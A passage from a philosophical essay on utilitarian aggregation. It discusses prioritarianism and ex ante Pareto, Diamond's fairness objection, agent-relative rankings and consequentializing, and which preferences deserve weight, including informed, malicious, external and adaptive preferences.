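If Ann and Bob each care about their expected welfare, both prefer the gamble, and by Bernoulli's hypothesis it is better for both. The prioritarian still ranks the sure thing higher. This ranking is coherent, because it maximises the expected value of a number, but it violates ex ante Pareto.

The prioritarian violates Pareto only under risk. The square root of a person's welfare rises whenever the welfare does, so when outcomes are certain, the prioritarian always prefers one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk name Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew Adler among the writers who have explored keeping Pareto for outcomes that are certain and dropping it for gambles.

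Whether this is reasonable seems to depend on how Ann's and Bob's luck is connected. Suppose one coin decides for both, so that Ann gets 1 and Bob gets nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails. Whichever way it lands, the square roots add up to 1, compared with 1.34 for the sure thing. A prioritarian who chose the gamble to satisfy Pareto would know in advance that she would get an outcome she considers worse. That is a good reason for her to reject the principle.

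Suppose instead that both get 1 on heads and both get nothing on tails. The expected square roots are the same as before, so she still prefers the sure thing. But now neither can end up worse off than the other, and she is overriding what is better for both without helping anybody else. Her only justification is that each of them would be very badly off if the coin landed tails, which Ann and Bob have already taken into account.

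The prioritarian could instead reject Bernoulli's hypothesis and say that the gamble is worse for Ann and for Bob, which lets her keep all of Harsanyi's premises (see the previous section). Broome considers the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It implies that staking all your welfare on a coin toss is better for you than not gambling, even if winning would only slightly more than double your welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the hypothesis indirectly, arguing that if everyone has to share one attitude to risk, neutrality stands out because it is neither cautious nor bold. That might be a good reason to choose neutrality if we had to pick one attitude for everybody, but it is weak evidence that caution is a mistake.

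### One person's loss and other people's gains

Achmiz doubts that the moral ranking satisfies the completeness axiom, an objection to utilitarianism that doesn't depend on how much he loves his mother. If he tortured Bob to save a million people, their survival would not make the torture any less bad for Bob. The world would be worse for Bob and better for the million, and Achmiz doubts that there is an impersonal viewpoint from which it is simply better.

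The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of this complaint, which is that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. Someone who visits the dentist gets a later benefit that makes up for the pain, but Bob gets nothing. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that the people who need help are also separate persons, each with only one life to live. Utilitarians can agree that Bob is distinct from them and still deny that this gives him a veto. The reply is convincing against the idea that a loss always needs compensation, because anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already rejects that idea. It is less convincing about torture, where even people who support such taxes may doubt that the victim's suffering can be compared with the benefits to others.

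Other critics accept the comparison but refuse to add up small gains. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is in severe pain in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching.

Derek Parfit tested this sort of view with the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of other people an extra minute each. If we apply the principle once for each person in a community of just over a million, everyone gains a year, but choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone about two years.

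A single choice with a lottery turns this into a conflict with ex ante Pareto. If a randomly chosen member of the community gets the year, each person's expected gain is about half a minute. If everyone else gets a minute instead, it is almost a full minute. Anyone who values extra time at a constant rate should prefer the minutes, so by ex ante Pareto they are better overall. If it makes no moral difference which person is chosen, independence implies that the minutes are also better when we know the person's name. A critic who still prefers to give the year has to reject ex ante Pareto, independence or this kind of impartiality, or deny that extra minutes are worth as much to people as a constant rate implies.

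### Diamond's coin toss

In a 1967 comment, also called *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of independence. We can adapt his objection to the summer school. An official has one free place and no connection with either applicant. The boy would gain 5.1 units of welfare from the place and the girl would gain 5. The official can give the place to the boy, give it to the girl, or toss a coin.

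Giving the place to the boy is slightly better than giving it to the girl. If we mix each option with an even chance of the boy getting the place, the first still gives it to him for certain, while the second becomes the coin toss. Independence therefore requires the official to prefer giving it to the boy, which also has the higher expected utility, 5.1 against 5.05. Many people would prefer the coin toss, because it gives the girl a fair chance and lowers expected utility by only 0.05.

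One simple formula that fits this judgement is the sum of the square roots of people's expected gains. The boy for certain scores about 2.26, the girl for certain about 2.24, and the coin toss about 3.18. The formula also satisfies ex ante Pareto. In the example of Ann and Bob, the gamble scores 0.71 per person and the sure thing 0.67, so the formula ranks the gamble higher, as they do. A prioritarian could adopt it and keep ex ante Pareto by giving up independence.

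Suppose the boy wins the toss. The official can now give him the place or toss again, and tossing again scores higher under the formula, for the same reason as before. If she always follows the formula, she will never give the place to anyone.

The official will answer that the girl has already had her chance. But then the boy getting the place after a fair toss is a different outcome from him getting it without one, much as staying home was a different outcome for the traveller when he could have gone to the mountains. If fairness adds 1 unit, the coin toss is worth 6.05, giving the boy the place for certain is still worth 5.1, and the official no longer violates independence.

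The official now has to explain what the extra unit is, and she can be coherent with either of two explanations. Being passed over without a chance may hurt the girl, in which case the unit is part of the girl's welfare and a utilitarian can count it too. Or unfairness may be bad even when it makes nobody's life worse, in which case the official rejects the Pareto principle for the same reason as the person who values the forest.

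### Accepting the ranking and doing something else

The mother can accept every premise about the moral ranking, agree that giving the place to the stranger's daughter ranks first, and still send her son. She might think she is falling short, as Singer thinks he does in his own spending. She might think that morality and her own concerns give her separate reasons to act, a conflict that troubled the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Or she might think that morality itself permits her not to do what is best.

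Philosophers have tried to turn this permission into a theory. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Schefflerian utilitarianism, ranks outcomes in two ways. One ranking counts only the welfare of people other than the agent. The other counts everyone's welfare but gives the agent's ten times the weight of anyone else's. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both.

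| Option | Welfare of others | Total with tenfold weight on the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |
| Send her son | 4 | −6 |
| Send the stranger's daughter | 6 | −4 |

On this theory, the mother may keep the money or send the stranger's daughter, but she may not send her son, because sending the daughter does better in both columns. The theory lets her favor herself or sacrifice her own interests, but not favor someone she loves. We could fix this by giving her son's interests extra weight too, but we would have to say how much, and the encyclopedia already calls the figure of ten arbitrary.

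### Values that depend on who is ranking

A defender of partiality may want to claim that a mother ought to rank her son first, not just that she may. The philosopher Thomas Nagel helped popularize a distinction between agent-neutral reasons, which anyone has, and agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. Everyone has some reason to want a child's pain to stop, but the child's parent has a further reason because the child is theirs. Agent-relative value applies the same idea to outcomes. The correct ranking of outcomes then depends on who is doing the ranking, so the mother's can put her son first even though his welfare is no more valuable than the girl's.

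Suppose Ann and Bob each have a child, and one of the children will gain 5 units. A person's own child has a weight of 2, and anybody else's has a weight of 0.1.

| Who is ranking | Ann's child gains 5 | Bob's child gains 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 10 |
| An official with no connection to either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We usually expect a moral view to apply to everyone in the same way, and this one does. It holds that each parent ought to favour their own child and the official ought to favour neither, without mentioning Ann or Bob by name. A view on which everybody, including Bob, ought to favour Ann's child would be much harder to defend. Ann's and Bob's rankings both violate Harsanyi's Principle of Impartiality, but they follow from a rule that applies equally to both parents.

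The philosopher James Dreier finds it plausible that it is fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if your child is more gifted than mine, it may be better overall for your child to survive, and yet I should prefer that mine does. Someone who thinks this can accept Harsanyi's whole argument as an account of which outcomes are better overall, and deny only that people always ought to prefer what is better overall. Achmiz goes further and doubts that there is an overall ranking at all.

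Parfit pointed out that agent-relative rankings can lead people to defeat their own aims. Suppose Ann can give her own child 4 units or Bob's child 6, and Bob has the corresponding choice. Ann weights her own child's units by 2 and Bob's child's by 0.1, so whatever Bob does, she ranks helping her own child higher (2 × 4 = 8, against 0.1 × 6 = 0.6). If both parents reason this way, each child gets 4. If each helped the other's child, each child would get 6, which both parents would prefer (a score of 12.6 instead of 8.4). Two utilitarians would reach this better result without discussion. Ann and Bob can still reach it by promising to help each other's children, as long as their morality gives them a reason to keep promises.

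### Restating moral theories as rankings

Rankings that depend on the agent can represent much more than love for one's family. In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) argued that whether a theory is agent-centred or agent-neutral matters more than whether it judges acts by their outcomes. He restates theories that don't judge acts by their outcomes by counting whatever is relevant about an act under that theory as part of the outcome. If breaking promises is wrong, an outcome that includes a broken promise ranks lower.

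An agent-neutral ranking can't capture everything people believe about promises. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. If each broken promise counts as −1 for everybody, breaking his promise scores −1 and keeping it scores −2, so Abe ought to break it. Most people think he ought to keep it. We can represent their view by having each person count their own broken promises as −3 and other people's as −1. For Abe, keeping his promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores −3, while for a bystander the scores are still −2 and −1, so the bystander can still hope that Abe breaks it.

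Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, claims that we can restate any plausible moral theory in this way. Some philosophers do so to keep the thought that attracts people to utilitarianism, that we should bring about the outcome we ought to prefer, while avoiding the theory's unwelcome demands. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that morality includes duties that don't derive from good outcomes, but he restates those duties as a ranking so that he can use decision theory when the facts are uncertain.

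Lazar's method requires a ranking that satisfies the axioms, and absolute prohibitions make this difficult. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests representing an absolute ban on lying by giving each agent's own lies infinite disvalue, but this would violate continuity, which excludes infinite weights. A very large finite disvalue would satisfy continuity, but then the agent would have to lie if that would save enough lives. Someone who believes in an absolute ban is therefore another critic who gives up coherence as a condition on morality.

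Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that restatement has stricter limits. On his most generous reading of the slogan "maximise the good", there must be exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and an act must be right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. He proves that a moral theory fits this description exactly when it meets three conditions.

The condition he calls agent neutrality requires the same options to be right whoever is choosing among them. Ann's and Bob's rankings fail it. Another condition rules out moral dilemmas by requiring that some available option always be right. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails this second condition if a person can face only options that violate somebody's right.

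The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates it requires only that we produce at least 80 per cent of the greatest total welfare available. If the available totals are 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and both are right. Whether we may produce 80 rather than 100 therefore depends on a third option, even if nobody chooses it, and no fixed ranking of worlds can represent that dependence.

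Brown anticipates the reply that Ann and Bob do share a goal, doing what is best relative to oneself, just as two runners share the goal of winning. We could express this goal as one large ranking that compares a world as Ann's with another as Bob's. But Ann never has to choose between being Ann and being Bob, so these comparisons affect nobody's choices. Many rankings that differ only in these comparisons would fit the theory equally well, so there would be no single "good" for everyone to maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends the opposite conclusion, that even an agent-neutral theory can include constraints like the one on Abe if people assess outcomes from a first-person point of view.

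Part of this dispute is about which views may be called "consequentialist". Brown claims only that agent-relative views give different people different things to maximise, not that they are incoherent. This is enough for a partial agent, because Ann and Bob can have different coherent utility functions while the same moral theory tells each of them to have their own.

Restating a theory doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. If so, the −3 in Abe's ranking records a judgement about promises and can't explain that judgement. Portmore replies that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer outcomes. Whichever of them is right, the fact that theories are so easy to restate weakens any argument from coherence to utilitarianism. Even if a coherent agent has to maximise something, defenders of promises,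 rights and families can all supply something to maximise, so coherence gives no special support to maximising the sum of everyone's welfare.

### Whether a relationship can justify unequal weights

A utilitarian can reply that equal weights are the natural starting point and that anyone who departs from them should give a reason. If Ann's welfare has a weight of 0.7 and Bob's 0.3, some difference between them should explain the gap, and the mere fact that she is Ann doesn't explain it. The philosopher R. M. Hare made the positive case that having equal concern for all people means giving their interests equal weight, which he said is "exactly what utilitarianism requires".

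The partialist answers that a relationship is a relevant difference. The mother can accept that her son matters no more than the girl and still say that she brought him into the world, that he relies on her, and that being a good mother consists partly in treating his needs as her responsibility. The extra weight she gives him then measures how much stronger her reasons are to help him than to help the girl. The girl's mother has equally strong reasons to favor her own daughter. Hare's argument doesn't refute this, because it starts from equal concern for all people, and the partialist denies that a mother is morally required to have it.

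A utilitarian can ask how much extra weight a relationship justifies. Nobody has a principle for deciding exactly how much more weight a mother should give her own child than a stranger, and if we choose the weights to fit our habits, our habits will seem justified. This is a fair complaint, but utilitarians have a similar problem with welfare itself. Nobody can say exactly how many headaches are as bad as a broken leg, yet we still think headaches matter. The partialist can say that a parent should give their own child more weight than a stranger but less than a million times as much, and admit that the right weight within that range is vague.

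It is harder to say which relationships count. Achmiz would give extra weight to his family, his friends and members of his culture. The argument from relationships supports favoring family and friends much better than favoring members of his culture, since he shares no history with most of them and they don't rely on him. If belonging to the same group were enough, a racist could defend his preferences with the same argument. The partialist needs to explain why friendship creates special reasons and race doesn't, and the explanation has to appeal to the value of friendship, not just to the weights people happen to have.

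Some defenders of family loyalty think they can justify it from an impartial starting point. In a 2003 essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, one writer imagines choosing a world without knowing who he will be in it. He would prefer a world where parents love their children and pay special attention to their needs over one where everybody tries to maximise total happiness. He infers that such attention is permissible and perhaps obligatory. He contrasts this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's argument, which depends on the bolder claim that it is morally efficient for people to look after their own friends and families.

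A utilitarian can accept both arguments, because they derive partial behaviour from equal weights. But they support partiality only where it makes the world better for people in general. Suppose the mother could send the stranger's daughter without harming her own relationship with her son, weakening anyone else's family or setting a bad example. The girl would still gain 6 and the son only 4. Jackson's argument would no longer give the mother a reason to choose her son. The essay's argument might, if a world of loving parents has to include parents who choose their own children even in cases like this. Someone who thinks the relationship itself gives her a reason to choose her son can approve of her choice without asking what kind of world it would help to create.

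## Which of other people's preferences deserve weight

Suppose the mother decides that a weight of 0.1 was too little for the stranger's daughter and raises it. She still has to decide which preferences to count. The girl wants the summer school place, but perhaps only because she believes the school has a swimming pool, or because she wants to make a classmate jealous. The girl's parents also want her to have it, and the mother may wonder whether their wish is a further reason to send her.

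Harsanyi's theorems imply that we should add up people's utilities, but the total depends on which preferences those utilities represent. He and his critics have proposed several ways to exclude preferences that shouldn't count.

### True preferences

In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Bernard Williams, Harsanyi defends a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. But he also thinks it absurd that we should have to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as much as reasonable ones. He therefore replaces people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive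 to rational choice.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the easy case of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a useless medicine because he thinks it is the best one. If Ron knew the medical facts, he would ask for the medicine that works, so that is the one he truly prefers.

Drug addiction is harder, because an addict can know all the facts and still both crave the drug and want to give it up. Harsanyi would go by what the addict concludes after careful reflection. If she decides to quit and seems serious about it, for instance by seeking medical help, quitting is her informed preference even if she seldom resists the craving. If she reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi also discards "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day and tastes people talk themselves into because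 they are fashionable.

In *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (1988), the economist Will Carrington Heath objects that this brings in an outside standard. He asks how much reflection is "due" and which information is "relevant". If Harsanyi's impartial observer imagines being Paul, who is only sometimes reasonable, she has to decide "which Paul to pretend to be", and Heath argues that she can do so only by her own standards of what is reasonable.

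This seems wrong about Ron. The observer needs only Ron's wish to recover and a medical fact, so she doesn't have to judge his aims. But Heath is right about the addict. An observer who sides with the calm addict against the craving one believes calm reflection is the better guide to what is good for a person. I believe that too, but it is a judgement about how people ought to make up their minds. Someone who thinks grief or love helps people see what matters would choose a different state of mind. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) admits that different ways of idealising preferences may give very different results, but says picking a plausible one is still better than counting preferences as they are. That is sensible advice, but we need a view about good judgement to tell which ones are plausible.

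Heath also worries about freedom. In the Bible, King Ahab offers Naboth a good price for his vineyard and Naboth refuses. Heath asks whether Harsanyi would force people like Naboth to sell, on the grounds that their preferences had obviously become distorted. But even if Naboth would be better off selling, it doesn't follow that anyone has the right to make him. A utilitarian does need a reason to leave him alone, and Harsanyi could reply that people attach utility to choosing freely. He held that view, although he stated it when discussing burdensome moral rules, not forced sales.

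### Malice and envy

Some people would want to hurt others even if they were fully informed and perfectly calm. Suppose 600 people would each gain 0.2 units of utility from watching the humiliation of a man who would lose 100. Their gains add up to 120, so the humiliation increases total utility by 20. Harsanyi would not count these gains, because he excludes what he calls clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are a person's true preferences.

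Harsanyi argues that our obligations to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. On this view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the malicious part of his personality is excluded, so his wish to watch someone being humiliated carries no weight even though his wish for a good dinner does.

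This is a moral argument, and not all utilitarians accept it. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart as one who disagreed. Smart's side can say that a sympathetic person should be glad of anybody's pleasure, however nasty its source, and that the humiliation is wrong only when the victim's pain outweighs the spectators' pleasure. Harsanyi's view is closer to what most people think about the 600 spectators, since few of us would want to know how many there were before deciding whether the humiliation was wrong.

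It is less clear which preferences are antisocial. Some of Andreoni and Miller's students gave up money to reduce the winnings of a stranger who stood to get far more than they did. Harsanyi would ignore their preference if they were envious, but perhaps he should not if they were objecting to an unfair division. Resentment raises the same difficulty, because a tenant cheated by his landlord has good reason to resent him. To sort these cases we need to know what is fair, which we had hoped to learn by adding up people's utilities. Harsanyi admits in a footnote that he has no clear test. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests but never gave a formal criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi says a satisfactory theory of legitimacy would be a major step forward.

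The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering", and contrasts it with accepting every preference and restricting the decisions that may result. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, describes the second approach as the classical liberal strategy, in which a charter of rights protects certain interests regardless of what the majority wants. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to examine anyone's motives.

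But rights don't cover everything. Nobody has a right to a playground, for example. Suppose a town can build only one, which would produce 60 units of welfare in a neighbourhood where a minority lives or 50 in another. If 200 bigots who live elsewhere each have a preference worth 0.1 units against the minority getting it, the first site's total falls to 40, below the second's 50. Anyone who thinks bigotry should have no influence here has to exclude those preferences from the sum.

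One of Goodin's defences of laundering is that people may have preferences about their own preferences. A man who is ashamed of a prejudice he learned as a child may want us to ignore it, in which case ignoring it respects his wishes. This defence doesn't apply to a man who is proud of his prejudice, which we can ignore only because we think he is wrong.

### Preferences about what other people get

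The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for themselves, from external preferences, which he defined as preferences for the "assignment of goods and opportunities to others" (quoted in Ng, 1999, *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*). Dworkin would exclude both the bigots' preference about the playground and a kind person's wish for the minority to have it, because both are external.

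Dworkin argued that utilitarianism appeals to people because it seems to count everybody equally, and that counting external preferences undermines this equality. His example was a town that has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If all these preferences are equally strong, the pool wins by 60 to 50. The swimmers win only because the admirers' preferences are added to their own, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them. The result would be the same if the 20 wanted the pool because they despised theatregoers.

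One might object that this filter also removes people's sense of justice. A woman who votes for a pool because poor children have nowhere else to swim has an external preference that seems much better than a selfish one. Dworkin's defenders can answer that we should treat her view as an argument. If the children's need is a good reason to build the pool, it is a good reason however many people recognise it, and counting her view as one more preference would misunderstand it. I find this convincing, but somebody then has to judge her argument, which can't be done by adding up preferences.

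Ignoring external preferences also conflicts with giving people what they unanimously want. Sen proved this with an example about a book, which Sen and Williams repeat in shorter form. A prudish man would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let a certain woman read it. The woman would most like him to read it, because she thinks it would do him good, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it.

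| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Nobody reads it | He reads it | She reads it |
| The woman | He reads it | She reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each person's preference decides whether that person reads the book, her reading it is best, nobody reading it is second, and his reading it is worst. This is because he would rather nobody read it than read it himself, while she would rather read it than have nobody read it. Yet both would prefer that he read it rather than her. Sen and Williams conclude that if rights matter in themselves, we may have to give up the principle that whatever everyone prefers is better.

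The economist James Mirrlees, in the same collection, would keep utilitarianism but ignore the man's unhappiness if he could simply decide not to mind what she reads. This seems fair when a prude objects to a book, but it requires us to say which feelings people can be expected to control. People will disagree about whether a father can be expected to control his unhappiness when his daughter leaves his religion.

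### A toy that everybody wants

It is easy to sympathise with Dworkin when people's preferences are malicious, but loving preferences can also distort the sum. Suppose two parents are considering buying their child an expensive toy. It would give the child 10 units of welfare, and paying for it would reduce each parent's welfare by 6 units. Each parent gives the child's welfare a weight of 0.7 and the other parent's no weight, and the child cares only about itself. The same kind of weighted sum we used for the partial parent gives these changes if they buy the toy.

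| | Own welfare | All-things-considered utility |
|---|---|---|
| Child | +10 | +10 |
| First parent | −6 | −6 + 0.7 × 10 = +1 |
| Second parent | −6 | −6 + 0.7 × 10 = +1 |
| Total | −2 | +12 |

Everybody wants the toy, but buying it reduces total welfare by 2. The totals differ because the second column counts the child's 10 units 2.4 times, once for the child and 0.7 times for each parent. It counts each parent's loss of 6 only once, because nobody else cares about it.

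Giving the three people different positive weights doesn't solve this, because all three utilities go up, so any such weighted sum goes up too. To get back to total welfare, we would have to add the parents' utilities and subtract 0.4 times the child's (1 + 1 − 4 = −2). But giving a child a negative weight because its parents love it would be perverse. It is better to add up each person's own welfare.

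The drawback of that remedy is that a utilitarian who accepts it must say that an outcome all three people want is worse. Ex ante Pareto requires buying the toy if we apply it to people's all-things-considered preferences. If we apply it to their welfare, it doesn't settle the matter, because the parents lose and the child gains. The utilitarian's verdict is easier to accept once we notice that the parents agree because each ignores the other's loss. If each gave the other parent's welfare a weight of 0.7 as well, each would score the purchase at −6 − 4.2 + 7, or −3.2, and neither would want it. Even if the purchase makes things worse overall, it doesn't follow that anybody should stop the parents from making it.

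Hatred produces a similar mistake. Suppose two neighbours are considering a lawsuit that would lower each one's welfare by 3 units, and each gives the other's welfare a weight of −2. Each neighbour's utility then changes by −3 + (−2 × −3), or +3. The lawsuit raises the sum of their utilities by 6 even though it lowers their total welfare by 6. Counting only each person's own welfare corrects both cases without requiring us to decide whether a motive is loving or spiteful.

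Ng thinks Harsanyi and Dworkin overlooked that people's feelings about each other are part of their welfare. If your happiness makes me happier, Ng calls this a "minding" effect and would count it. If I would give something up for you without being any happier for it, I have a pure concern for you, which Ng would ignore. Harsanyi's later work, by contrast, excluded all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

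This makes a large difference to the total welfare from the toy. If the parents feel no joy when the child plays with it, the correct total is −2. If each gets 1.5 units of joy, they lose only 4.5 each, and the total is +1. If the 7 units that each parent gets from the child's 10 are entirely joy, each parent gains 1 unit, and +12 is correct. Two couples could buy the same toy for the same price, one raising total welfare by 12 and the other lowering it by 2, and an observer could not tell from the purchases which couple was which.

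Some economists told Ng that pure concern, meaning concern for others apart from any effect on one's own happiness, doesn't exist. Ng replied with a thought experiment. The Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. Either way you will forget the choice, so you can't enjoy having been kind or suffer from guilt. Most people would presumably press the second button, even though it leaves them slightly less happy.

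The case for counting feelings is strong for a mother's grief for her child, but counting them has awkward consequences. Ng imagines a lottery to decide which of two people must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would suffer from the loss. Ng says most people would hope that the second survives. They probably would, but counting the relatives' suffering also means that lonely people's deaths matter less, and some readers will think that the lottery should at least be fair. Counting feelings also means giving weight to the 600 spectators again, because they really would enjoy the humiliation. Ng accepts that we may have to disregard many such feelings in practice, because of the difficulties and side effects of counting them, whereas Harsanyi would disregard the spectators' preferences on principle.

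### Wanting little because one has little

The filters so far remove preferences, but people can also fail to want something they ought to have. The political theorist Jon Elster named this problem "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In their introduction, Sen and Williams point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to think of wanting it. If we went by the strength of people's desires, we would give such a person's freedom little weight, and an effect of the oppression would become part of its justification.

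De Vita gives the example of a boy in north-eastern Brazil who can't go to school because he has to work. He and his parents may well prefer more income to schooling. A policy that satisfies their preferences would raise his income and leave him out of school. De Vita thinks we should instead ask what would have to change in the boy's life for education to become important to him.

Harsanyi's informed preferences help with part of this problem. If the boy doesn't know how much more he could earn after finishing school, we can count what he would want if he knew. But his family may already understand the value of education and need his wages to eat. Their preference is then a sensible response to bad options, and more information won't change it.

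Preferences can also depend on the policy we want them to guide. De Vita cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the "endowment effect", in which people value something more because they already have a right to it. Suppose villagers without a school would rather have a new road than a school, but after ten years with a school would refuse to exchange it for a road. We should build the road if we go by their preferences beforehand, and the school if we go by the ones they would have afterwards. Neither set is obviously less informed, so we have to decide whether schooling is worth more than the villagers first thought.

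Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefer to ask what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can read, stay healthy and move about safely. Nussbaum goes further and defends a list of central capabilities that everyone ought to have. On this approach, a woman who has stopped hoping for an education has as strong a claim to one as a woman who demands it.

The danger is that we stop listening to people whose lives differ from ours. A monk who fasts for two weeks isn't doing so because he has low expectations, and someone who takes up chess after an injury ends her running career has adapted admirably. Elster's own answer was to look at how the preference arose, and to be suspicious when people come to dislike an option because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. Another safeguard is to give people the option and let them decide whether to use it.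 We could pay the boy's family enough to live without his wages and then see if he goes to school. This is less intrusive than overruling them, but it still requires a judgement about which options matter, since nobody thinks we must build a casino in every village in case people there have learned not to want one.

Some people have the opposite problem of wanting too much. De Vita discusses an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow in which one person is content with water and soy flour and another is terribly unhappy without fine food and wine. Making them equally satisfied would mean giving the second person far more. This counts against equalising satisfaction, but de Vita also uses it against Harsanyi, who wants to maximise total satisfaction. A utilitarian gives the next dollar to whoever gains the most from it, and that need not be the person with expensive tastes. Even when it is,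 we may think that person has no claim on other people's money to pay for those tastes. Dworkin argued that we can't judge whether a claim is reasonable by the strength of the preference behind it, and that seems right here.

### Counting happiness instead

Harsanyi discards preferences that come from ignorance or compulsion, because satisfying them wouldn't serve people's real interests. Ng thinks Harsanyi should have gone further, because even fully informed preferences can be bad for the people who have them. Ng would count happiness directly and treat preferences as important only because satisfying them usually makes someone happy.

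Ng describes a newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned about 600 yuan a month and wanted a mobile phone that cost more than 9,000, though he had no practical use for it. He half-starved himself for over four months, spent his savings, borrowed another 2,000 yuan and bought the phone, then fainted while cycling around to show it to his friends. He may not have known that he would faint, but Ng doubts that showing off the phone could have made up for the hardship even if he hadn't. Ng also interviewed a healthy young man who said he would save nothing even at annual interest rates of hundreds of per cent. He agreed that he would save only when Ng asked him to suppose that each dollar would become a million the next year.

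Ng says people act against their own happiness partly because natural selection shaped their drives to produce offspring, not to make them happy. That is a reason to be wary of those drives, but it doesn't clearly favour happiness over preferences, because Ng also says that natural selection gave us pleasure as a reward for eating and mating. If our preferences were discredited because they came from natural selection, our pleasures would be too.

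Ng's main argument is that we can feel directly that enjoyment is good and suffering is bad, and can't feel this about anything else. Everything else we want, such as money or freedom, would then be valuable because it leads to happiness. Harsanyi disagrees. He says that we want real success and real love from other people, and would not settle for an illusion of them even if we could never tell the difference. Sigmund Freud, dying of a painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. If we judged by pleasure and pain alone, we would have to say he chose badly.

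Harsanyi also objects that happiness theory makes true altruism impossible, because it implies that parents help their children for their own pleasure. This doesn't apply to Ng, who used the Devil's buttons to argue that true altruism exists. Someone can believe that only happiness is good for people without believing that everyone pursues only their own. The fool's paradise is a better objection. Suppose two women feel equally happy, but one has loving friends and the other's friends secretly despise her. Ng has to say their lives are going equally well so far. Most of us would want our daughter to be the first woman, and I doubt this is only because we fear the second will find out.

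Counting happiness instead of preferences doesn't solve the problem of sour grapes either. As Sen has pointed out, people who have little often learn to take pleasure in small things, and a cheerful woman without rights may report being happier than an anxious woman with them. Ng could say that the cheerful woman is better off in that respect, and that rights usually make people happier in the long run. Anyone who thinks she has a strong claim to those rights, however cheerful she is, needs another measure of how well her life is going.

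Many of these disputes matter less in practice. Ng allows that satisfying people's preferences may usually be the best way to make them happy, and Tomasik estimates that his own selfish preferences match his happiness about 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, we have to decide whether a person's life goes well when they are happy, as Ng holds, or when their own preferences are satisfied, as the principle of preference autonomy holds.

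### Who counts at all

Before we combine people's preferences, we have to choose whose to include. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) discusses proposals for machines that would act on society's combined ethical views. The designers would first have to decide whose views to include, and Baum argues that they can't leave this decision to the combined views, because those don't exist until somebody has made it. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

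We need a reason for counting some people's preferences that doesn't come from their own votes, because a vote can support whichever group we chose to consult. Suppose a village has four landowners, who think only landowners should count, and six labourers, who think everybody should. The landowners alone would vote to leave out the labourers, while a majority of all ten villagers would vote to include them.

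Baum's hard cases include violent criminals, animals and future generations. Children are another, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum suggests that leaving children out may not matter much, because their parents care about them. We can check this with the toy. If we include only the parents and count all their preferences, the toy scores +2, because their concern gives the child's welfare a total weight of 1.4. If we also remove external preferences, as Dworkin recommends, the score falls to −12 and the child's welfare has no weight.

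It is risky to filter out external preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to others, before deciding whose welfare counts. Ignoring parents' concern for their child avoids double counting only if the child's welfare is already in the sum. If only people count, a neglected dog's welfare isn't in the sum, so the same argument gives no reason to ignore a kind person's concern for the dog. If we ignore that concern anyway, the dog's suffering matters only when it upsets somebody.

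Whether we count preferences or feelings can also affect who is included. Ng thinks future computers with preferences but no feelings would have no moral claim on us, while animals have one because they can suffer. Tomasik, who leans towards counting preferences, is willing to give an extremely small weight even to a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

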